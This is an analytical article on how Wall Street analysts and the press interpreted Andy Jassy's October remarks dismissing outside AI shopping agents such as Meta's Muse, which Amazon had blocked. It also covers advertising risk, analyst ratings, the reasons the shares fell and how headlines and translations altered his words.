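The analysts who responded to Jassy's remarks in October were relying on one disappointing quarter from Amazon, seven weeks of experience with Muse, and the usage numbers that Amazon and Meta had chosen to publish. The Thanksgiving figures were not yet available. Their doubts were mostly about later years, whereas Jassy had described how few customers were using outside agents so far.

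### Justin Post's test for Amazon

Constantin reports that some analysts saw Muse as a test for Amazon, including Justin Post of Bank of America, who said so in a research note that week. Axios covered the note on 29 October, the day of the call, so Post may well have written it before hearing Jassy.

After Amazon launched its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in May, Post's team wrote that it "should benefit" as more people used it, according to the Miami Herald. The team's reasoning was presumably that Amazon learns more about a customer from each conversation, which improves the answers and brings the customer back. The newspaper's writer also expected investors to like the assistant's scheduled purchases, which could raise the total value of goods sold.

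Post's two notes are compatible. Meta had not yet released Muse in May, and Amazon's assistant can improve as customers use it even while an outside agent takes some of them elsewhere before they open Amazon's store. Jassy would answer that more than 400 million people had used Amazon's assistant and few were doing much shopping through anyone else's. But this isn't an equal comparison, because Amazon's assistant operates inside its store and Amazon keeps the outside one out.

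A fairer test would be whether people buy less from Amazon after they start using Muse. A company with card data, perhaps Bank of America, could compare new Muse users' spending at Amazon over several months with that of similar people who had not set it up. If the Muse users spent less at Amazon and more at Walmart and Best Buy, Amazon would be losing sales, and the loss would not show up in its own usage figures.

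### The "open question" about advertising

Emily Collins, a research director at the advisory firm Forrester, was more concerned with advertising. In a note on the day of the call, Collins wrote that the extent to which agents change where people discover products, and where ads can influence them, "remains an open question for all of Big Tech." MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026) introduces this comment by saying that analysts "aren't convinced" Amazon's ad business is safe, but on this point it quotes only Collins, who did not predict that the business would suffer.

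Jassy and Collins can both be right. If few people use agents in 2026, agents can't have hurt that year's advertising much, but many more people may use them in 2029. Collins's point also applies to people who find a product through a chatbot and then order it from Amazon themselves.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, also reported weaker advertising growth than analysts expected that week. Amazon's main explanation, the change in Prime Day's timing, can't apply to Alphabet. The advertising market may have weakened for both companies, or AI may have begun to change where people look for products. One quarter of results from two companies isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Alphabet sells many kinds of advertising that have little to do with shopping.

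许 reports that the investment banks Jefferies and Goldman Sachs also listed the effect of shopping agents on advertising among their three main questions about Amazon. The other two were whether Amazon was adding data-centre capacity at the right pace for demand, and how much its spending would reduce its cash. This is 许's summary of the banks' notes, which is weaker evidence of their views than a quotation. 许 also puts the worry about agents directly after a comment by Jeffrey Favuzza of Jefferies, so readers could easily mistake it for his. In the parts of the same note that MarketWatch reports, Favuzza discusses Amazon's sales forecasts and its cloud business.

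Brent Thill, another Jefferies analyst, called the quarter's results "mostly weak". 许 adds that analysts did not fully accept Amazon's explanation for the advertising slowdown, because growth had fallen so far short of expectations. But the combined figures for the second and third quarters suggest that moving Prime Day explains most of the slowdown.

Analysts have good reason to care whether the slowdown lasts. If Amazon's $78 billion of annual advertising revenue grew 18% a year, it would reach about $128 billion in three years, compared with about $110 billion at 12%. The difference of nearly $19 billion a year would greatly affect profit, because ads cost Amazon much less to supply than parcels do.

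Goldman evidently doesn't expect agents to seriously hurt Amazon soon. It forecasts that the company's total revenue will rise from about $825 billion in 2026 to $962 billion in 2027, an increase of $137 billion. If the cloud business grows 40% from its current annual rate of $184 billion, it would add about $74 billion of that. The rest of Amazon, including the store and its ads, would have to add more than $60 billion.

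### The case for Amazon's position

The argument most favourable to Amazon is that it has more data about its customers. On the April call, Jassy argued that shoppers may prefer to start with the agent of a retailer they already use, because that retailer knows more about them, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Says Rufus Gives It an Edge in Agentic Commerce Race*. Amazon has each customer's past orders, addresses and browsing history, and knows what similar customers have bought. PYMNTS thought this data gave Amazon a practical advantage, but that Amazon still had to use it to make a better agent than a general-purpose tool.

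Data on similar customers supports Jassy's case better than his deodorant example did. Someone buying their first air purifier has no past purifier orders, but Amazon may know which model other people with small flats and cats bought and kept. Muse could read the public reviews but not Amazon's purchase and return records.

The maker of an outside agent could reply that Amazon's records are biased too. Customers tend to buy what Amazon shows them first, and sellers pay for many of those top positions. An assistant that learns from past purchases may therefore recommend a purifier partly because its manufacturer once paid for a high one. The assistant's data would also include little about a better model that only Best Buy sells. Amazon's data probably gives it a much larger advantage in choosing among the products in its store than in telling a customer to shop elsewhere.

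Mark Shmulik of Bernstein, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo and Jeffrey Wlodarczak of Pivotal Research all kept their "buy" ratings on Amazon's shares between 21 and 28 September, just after the company blocked Muse. Of the 41 analysts listed on Google's page for the shares, 39 recommended buying, two recommended holding and none recommended selling. These ratings do not necessarily show support for Amazon's position on outside shopping agents.

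| Firm | Rating after the October results | Target price for the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Buy | $375 |
| Jefferies | Buy | $330 |
| Wedbush | Outperform | $298, down from $310 |

The Goldman and Jefferies figures come from 许, and the Wedbush figures come from Garza (2026), *Amazon.com (NASDAQ:AMZN) Stock Gets Price Target Trim from Wedbush*. Wedbush cut its target by about 4%, a mild response to a quarter with several disappointments.

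These ratings are weak evidence about shopping agents. Bank analysts seldom advise selling a large company's shares, and much of Amazon's expected growth comes from its cloud business. Jassy forecast on the call that cloud revenue would grow 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and could reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. An analyst who believed that forecast could recommend the shares even if they thought Jassy was entirely wrong about Muse.

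### Why the shares fell

Amazon's shares fell more than 5% in after-hours trading when the company released its results. In *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, D'Innocenzio (2026) wrote that investors "focused on the core business" despite strong cloud growth. Later that evening, MarketWatch reported that the shares were down nearly 7%.

Jassy's remark could not have caused the initial 5% fall, because D'Innocenzio's article reports that fall and describes the call as still to come. ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, is timestamped 4:53 p.m. in New York. The remark could only have affected the later movement, when investors were also hearing about the cloud forecast and Amazon's spending plans.

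Reporters gave several other reasons for the fall. Revenue was $201.9 billion, slightly below the $202.2 billion analysts expected, and earnings were $1.89 a share, below the expected $1.97. Cloud revenue grew 39.3%, which beat the published average of analysts' forecasts, but Thill said large investors had been hoping for more than 40%. Amazon also forecast an operating profit of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion for the holiday quarter. According to Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, that range was lower than analysts had predicted.

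The cost of AI also worried investors. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment. Herrera reports that its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Shortly before the results, Phillips (2026) predicted in *Alphabet Failed Wall Street's New AI Test. Amazon Takes It Tonight* that investors' reaction would depend on how Amazon's cloud growth compared with its spending.

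Alphabet had reported the evening before, with similar worries about cash, and its shares fell about 12% on Thursday. Amazon's shares also fell, probably by about 4% before investors saw its results. The share prices beside FinancialContent's *Amazon (NASDAQ:AMZN) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026) show Amazon down 4.25% at $243.79. That was probably Thursday's closing price, since Jefferies described its $330 target as about 35% above the current price, which implies a price of about $244.

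Herrera, D'Innocenzio and MarketWatch do not link any of the fall to shopping agents. Herrera calls Muse a threat to Amazon, but in a passage about the company's AI strategy. 许 comes closer, writing that uncertainty over advertising, and over agents in particular, made it hard for analysts to be fully confident in Amazon's growth. But 许 does not say that this moved the price.

Some investors may still have sold because they linked the weak advertising figure to Muse, but the share price can't show how many did. Monday 21 September would be a better day to examine, because Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before and was not reporting results. Even then, the direction would be hard to interpret, since the shares might rise because the block protected Amazon's ads or fall because investors saw it as a sign that Amazon was vulnerable.

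### Zuckerberg on retailers that hold back

Zuckerberg commented on reluctant retailers the week before Amazon's call, so he was not replying to Jassy. "Obviously, not everyone wants to be an early adopter. That's fine," he said, as quoted in Herrera's article on Jassy's comments. He did not name Amazon in the quoted passage, though it was the largest retailer to have turned Muse away.

Amazon opened its own assistant to shoppers in 2024 and already sends Buy for Me to other merchants' sites, but it objects to other companies' agents in its own store. The phrase "early adopter" fits this position badly because it implies that every retailer will let outside agents in and some are just slower than others. It better describes a shop that is waiting to see whether Muse works.

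That objection would remain even if Muse became more accurate, because it would still bypass Amazon's ads. Sirois (2026) made a similar point for investors in September in *Amazon Vs. Meta*, describing a fight over who controls the moment when a shopper decides to buy. Sirois added that the two companies have a multibillion-dollar partnership, which gives both a reason to avoid a lasting dispute.

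Zuckerberg's promise to work with retailers on terms that suit them was more generous than Meta's conduct in September, when it declined to remove Amazon's store from Muse. He may have meant only that Meta would be flexible about payment or data once a retailer agreed to take part. The promise still left a deal possible, as Jassy's remarks did.

### How headlines changed the message

Journalists had several things to choose from in Jassy's remarks: his low opinion of outside agents, the audience for Amazon's own assistant, and his expectation of working with outside agents later. They could also add that Amazon had blocked Muse and earned money from ads that Muse would skip. Four of the fuller reports made these choices:

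| Report | Opens with | 400 million users | Block of Muse | Advertising | Plan to work with outside agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera, on the remarks | Jassy telling investors not to worry | Yes | Yes | Explains that Muse bypasses Amazon's ads | No |
| Constantin | Few people shopping through outside agents | Yes | Yes | Gives Jassy's denial that agents hurt ad growth | Yes |
| MarketWatch | The share price | Yes | Yes | Quotes Collins's doubts | No |
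| 许 | Cloud ambitions and weak advertising | Yes | Yes | Treats agents as a long-term risk | No |

The most important omission, shown in the last column, is Jassy's plan to work with outside agents later, which Herrera's article leaves out. Its readers learn that Jassy thinks little of outside agents and that Amazon has blocked one, and could reasonably conclude that Amazon means to keep them all out. Constantin's article includes the plan, so Jassy sounds more like he is putting off a deal than refusing one. But Herrera clearly explains Amazon's financial interest, and without that explanation readers may think Jassy's opinion of the agents is neutral.

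Constantin's article has two headlines. The one for search engines and social media is "Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse." The word "after" could suggest that the block helped Amazon reach that number, but the total covers 12 months, and Amazon had been blocking Muse for less than six weeks. The headline on the page itself is "Amazon wants Alexa for Shopping, not Muse, to be how people shop its store." It describes Amazon's aim but does not indicate whether customers share it.

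Moore's TechRadar headline led with the dismissal, describing Jassy as "not worried", and the line below it added that the agents "still have a long way to go." Jassy's quoted phrase, "still not great", is less specific about how much improvement is needed. It could apply to an experience that needs only a few fixes, such as a reliable checkout.

The message changed further in translation. On 30 October, 环球网's *亚马逊CEO评价第三方AI购物助手* (2026) retold Herrera's article for Chinese readers under a headline that called the agents "not outstanding". That is milder than Jassy's remark, because "not great" in English usually means rather poor, while a good product may still not be outstanding. The summary, though, attributed to Jassy the belief that such agents would not have a major effect on Amazon's business. That claim seems to come from Herrera's opening line about not worrying, which was a paraphrase.

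In Argentina, iProUP's *CEO de Amazon desestima los agentes de compras con IA* (2026) made the remark harsher. Its 4 November headline said Jassy had explained why the agents "aún no sirven", roughly "are still no use", and the quotation marks make this look like a translation of his words. The summary below the headline was closer to the original, but it called the experience inferior to buying from a retailer, whereas Jassy had said only that it was no more convenient.

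许's report changed a different detail, saying that Amazon disclosed on the earnings call that it had blocked Muse. That would make the call look like a direct attack on Meta, but the block had been public since September. MarketWatch, which covers many of the same points in nearly the same order, mentions the block as background and does not attribute that information to anyone on the call.

Coverage of Jassy's November comments divided in much the same way. The Chinese technology site IT之家 led with Amazon not ruling out outside agents if they offered a good experience. A newsflash from 新浪财经 introduced the comments as remarks on not opening Amazon's site to agents. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second would have been more useful to a shopper who wanted to use Muse at Amazon that week.
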